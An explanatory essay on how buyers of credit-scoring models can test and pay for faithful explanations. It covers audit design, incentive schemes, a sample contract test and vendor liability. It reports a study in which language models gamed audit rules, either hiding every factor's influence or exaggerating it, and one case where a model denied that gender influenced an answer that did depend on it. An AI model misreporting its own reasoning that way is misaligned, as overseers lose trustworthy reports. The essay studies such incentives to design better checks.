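Trade secrecy may discourage vendors from offering simple models. Babic and Cohen speculate that companies favor deep learning partly because competitors find it hard to reverse-engineer or even evaluate. A customer could copy a three-rule model and cancel its subscription, so a vendor might prefer to sell a black box with an explanation tool, even if the simple model were just as accurate. A buyer could avoid this problem by paying upfront for the development work instead of paying for an annual licence.

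The label "interpretable" also needs checking because, according to FinRegLab, models described as inherently interpretable can still involve complex mathematics. Most lenders combine limits on the model with explanation tools. For example, they may force the predicted risk to rise with the number of late payments, then use SHAP to analyse the rest.

Babic and Cohen think companies should use an interpretable model by default but be free to choose a black box if there is evidence that it is more suitable. They oppose a general ban on black boxes because it could hold back innovation, but they would accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability in decisions about organ transplants or criminal justice. In a review for the legal scholarship website Jotwell, Nicholson Price suggests that for many medical systems, better performance might be worth some loss of understanding.

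Babic and Cohen discuss Gillian Hadfield's view that a bank can justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if something else caused the model's decision. A buyer who agreed with Hadfield would see little point in paying for faithful explanations.

Babic and Cohen reply with an example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but says he did so because the gap had grown too large, the follower will misjudge the leader's next move, and they may crash. A refused applicant who plans her next application around a false reason faces a milder version of the same problem. People can't always identify their own motives, so courts have to tolerate some uncertainty about why a judge ruled as she did. But an interpretable model's actual reasons are always available, so Babic and Cohen see no need to tolerate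 false ones. Their view matches US credit law, which already requires lenders to state the factors they actually used.

### Checks that reward leaving things out

A buyer who tests a product's explanations can still create the wrong incentive by testing only the factors the explanations mention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, using language models that rate how much each part of a question influenced their answer.

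A checker tests a rating by replacing that part of the question several times and counting how often the answer changes. If the model's rating is p, the true rate of change is Δ, and the checker tries n replacements, the expected penalty for each check is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term is zero if the rating is true. The second is noise, because a few replacements give only a rough estimate of Δ, and it penalizes even an honest model. If the checker tests factors in proportion to their ratings, it never tests factors rated zero, so a model can avoid every penalty by rating everything zero.

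Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a perfectly rational agent would do. They used the influences they had measured in five Qwen and DeepSeek models, with 200 questions from each of four benchmarks.

| How the checker chooses factors | Rated truthfully | Left out | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| The same, with a bonus for each rated factor it checks | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
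| Independently of the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The bonus was meant to discourage omissions, but it made the agent exaggerate factors that had no influence. Choosing the checks independently of the ratings solved both problems. About 98% of the ratings were truthful even when the checker chose only 10% of its checks this way and the rest according to the ratings. This doesn't require any extra checks.

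But choosing 10% of checks independently isn't always enough. Suppose that every factor changes the answer half the time and the checker tries three replacements. Noise then gives an honest model a penalty of 0.083 per check, or 0.83 over ten checks. A model that rates everything zero faces only the one independent check, where its penalty is 0.25 + 0.083, or 0.33, so it gains by hiding everything. With ten replacements, the penalty is 0.25 for honesty and 0.275 for hiding everything, so honesty has the lower penalty. A checker limited to three replacements would have to choose more than a quarter of its checks independently to get the same result.

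The five real models followed these incentives when the researchers listed the expected reward for each possible report. They almost always hid everything under the first rule in the table and told the truth under the third. They adapted much less when given only a description of the rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they moved in the predicted direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to design checks than about how current models behave without such prompting.

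The models' ratings were often wrong even when the researchers simply asked for honest ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the measured influence, the average was 0.97 for maths problems, 0.78 for questions about several documents, 0.71 for questions about social bias and 0.46 for yes/no questions that need general knowledge. In one bias question, Helen does badly on the maths part of an engineering interview and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths and rated gender's influence at zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the gender details.

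A lender doesn't rate its factors like this, but it could exploit the same kind of check. Suppose an examiner samples refusal letters and changes only the factors the letters name, as in the check suggested earlier for regulators. A lender whose model uses both postcode and credit history could name only credit history and pass. To catch this, the examiner would also need to change some unnamed factors, and choose them without looking at the letter.

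### Paying for reasons

A buyer could also reward good explanations directly. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes experts advising a supervisor who has to forecast an event, such as whether a company will default. The experts' reasons are useful because experts often rely on the same information. If two experts each give a 70% chance of default, the supervisor needs to know whether they have separate evidence or read the same report, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

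The scheme pays each expert according to how much her advice improves the supervisor's forecast, measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. If her advice raises the forecast from 50% to 80%, she earns log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the event happens and loses log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, if it doesn't. So she has no reason to exaggerate her confidence.

But this payment alone doesn't make the adviser explain herself, because a number without reasons would move the forecast just as much with less effort. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring any advice without reasons. They prove that honest forecasts and honest reasons are then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.

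The result is about experts with private information, and it is difficult to apply to explanation tools because the scheme depends on everyone eventually learning whether the event happened, and nobody later learns the true reason for a refusal. A buyer could create a similar outcome with a perturbation test. The tool would predict how the model's score will change when, say, the card balance falls. The buyer would then run the model and base the vendor's fee on the prediction error. The buyer would have to choose the changes, because otherwise the vendor could pick the ones its tool predicts best.

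A buyer could more easily copy the commitment by announcing that it will reject any bid without test results, however good the product looks. This works only if the buyer follows through, which may be hard when the only vendor without results offers the lowest price.

### A test for the contract

A buyer that writes a test into its contract has to make sure the test measures faithfulness. In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) proposes a monitoring score that a buyer might use. Half of each explanation's quality score depends on how much of the prediction the top features account for, 30% on whether SHAP and LIME agree, and 20% on whether explanations of similar decisions stay stable over time. None of these parts involves changing an input and rerunning the model. An accurate SHAP explanation could score lower for disagreeing with LIME, which did badly on complex credit models in the 2023 tests. Pathak's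 evidence comes from a single fraud detection system at an unnamed company.

The following illustrative draft, with invented figures, is for a lender buying a credit model and a tool that writes the model's reasons for refusal. It uses FinRegLab's perturbation test, but its choice of checks does not depend on the refusal letter.

1. The vendor fixes the model, the tool, their settings and the reference group. It gives the buyer a list that assigns every input of the model to one of 14 reasons.
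2. The buyer then selects 400 refused applicants at random from the past year. The tool names four reasons for each.
3. For each applicant, the buyer tests all 14 reasons, whether or not the tool named them. It replaces the inputs behind each reason with those of 20 approved applicants in turn, and records the average fall in predicted risk.
4. The buyer picks one named reason and one unnamed reason at random for each applicant. The tool wins if the named reason produces the larger fall. If there is a tie, the buyer changes all four named reasons together, then four random unnamed ones, and compares the results. A second tie counts as a loss.
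5. The tool passes if it wins for at least 320 applicants (80%), and if an unnamed reason produces a larger fall than every named reason for no more than 40 applicants (10%).
6. If the tool fails, the vendor has 60 days to fix it, and the buyer repeats the test on new applicants. After a second failure, the buyer may cancel the contract and recover its fees.
7. The buyer may repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the tool.

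A tool that picked its reasons at random would win about 200 of the 400 comparisons, so it would have almost no chance of passing. A tool that wins 75% of comparisons in the long run would reach the 80% mark in only about 1 test in 100, and one that wins 85% would miss it in fewer than 1 in 100. Testing 100 applicants would be cheaper, but the 75% tool would then pass about 15 times in 100.

The full test takes 112,000 runs of the model (400 × 14 × 20). A lender with its own copy of the model could probably do this quickly. A vendor would charge $5,600 for the runs at five cents per score, but $112,000 at a dollar per score, so the buyer should agree on the price of test runs before signing.

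In the earlier postcode example, the tool would fail because replacing the applicant's credit history wouldn't lower the predicted risk, while replacing her postcode would. A letter that correctly named both a bankruptcy and a default could still win even if either one alone was enough for a refusal, because the tie-break changes them together.

A vendor could cheat most easily in the list in the first clause. If the vendor assigned postcode to "Limited credit experience", changing that reason would also change the postcode, and the false letter would pass. FinRegLab similarly warns that careless grouping can hide how a model works. Someone at the buyer has to read the list and judge whether an applicant would recognise each input from the reason given.

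The second pass mark is also based on the assumption that a good letter lists the changes that would help the applicant most. Even a perfectly calculated SHAP explanation might fail this test, because SHAP divides the joint effect of several factors among them. A buyer that instead wanted the letter to show each factor's fair share of the decision would need a different test. In either case, the buyer could first try the test on a linear model whose correct reasons it knows, and set the pass mark a little below the score those reasons get.

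### Publishing results by vendor

A contract test protects only the buyer that runs it, but publishing the result would help other buyers too. If the 2023 study had named its vendors, a small lender could have dropped the worst tools from its list without hiring a specialist, and a good vendor would have benefited from its extra spending.

Vendors with poor tools would probably refuse to take part. Buyers could treat a missing result as a bad one, or buy only from vendors that allow their results to be published. Vendors might also tune their tools to a well-known test, so the testers would need to change the data and models regularly.

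A published result is also only a rough guide to how well a tool will work for a particular buyer, because a method can do well on one kind of model and badly on another, as LIME did. A table of results would need to show the type of model, the reference group and the random baseline. A buyer would still want to run a smaller test on its own model.

### Making vendors pay for false claims

Vendors would have more reason to test their own tools if false claims about accuracy cost them money. Suppose a contract makes the vendor pay $1 million if its tool fails the buyer's test. If faithful tools fail 10% of the time and unfaithful ones 90%, the vendor of a faithful tool would pay $100,000 on average and the vendor of an unfaithful one $900,000. A vendor that knew its tool was unfaithful would have to charge much more or refuse to sign, and the buyer could take either as a warning.

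This works only if the buyer tests the tool. If it tests in one year out of ten, the average annual difference between the two vendors shrinks from $800,000 to $80,000. A small vendor might also be unable to pay. A vendor that sincerely believes in a bad tool would sign anyway, and the buyer would then at least get some compensation, but the refused applicants would get nothing unless the contract or the law provided for them.

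Vendors can also avoid liability by promising less. A claim that explanations are "clear" or "defensible" is hard to prove false, and "locally accurate" has a technical meaning that a misleading explanation can satisfy. Harsher penalties for false claims might lead vendors to describe their explanations as approximate. A buyer can prevent this by drafting the claim, so that the vendor promises that its explanations will pass a named test on the buyer's own applicants, rather than promising general accuracy.
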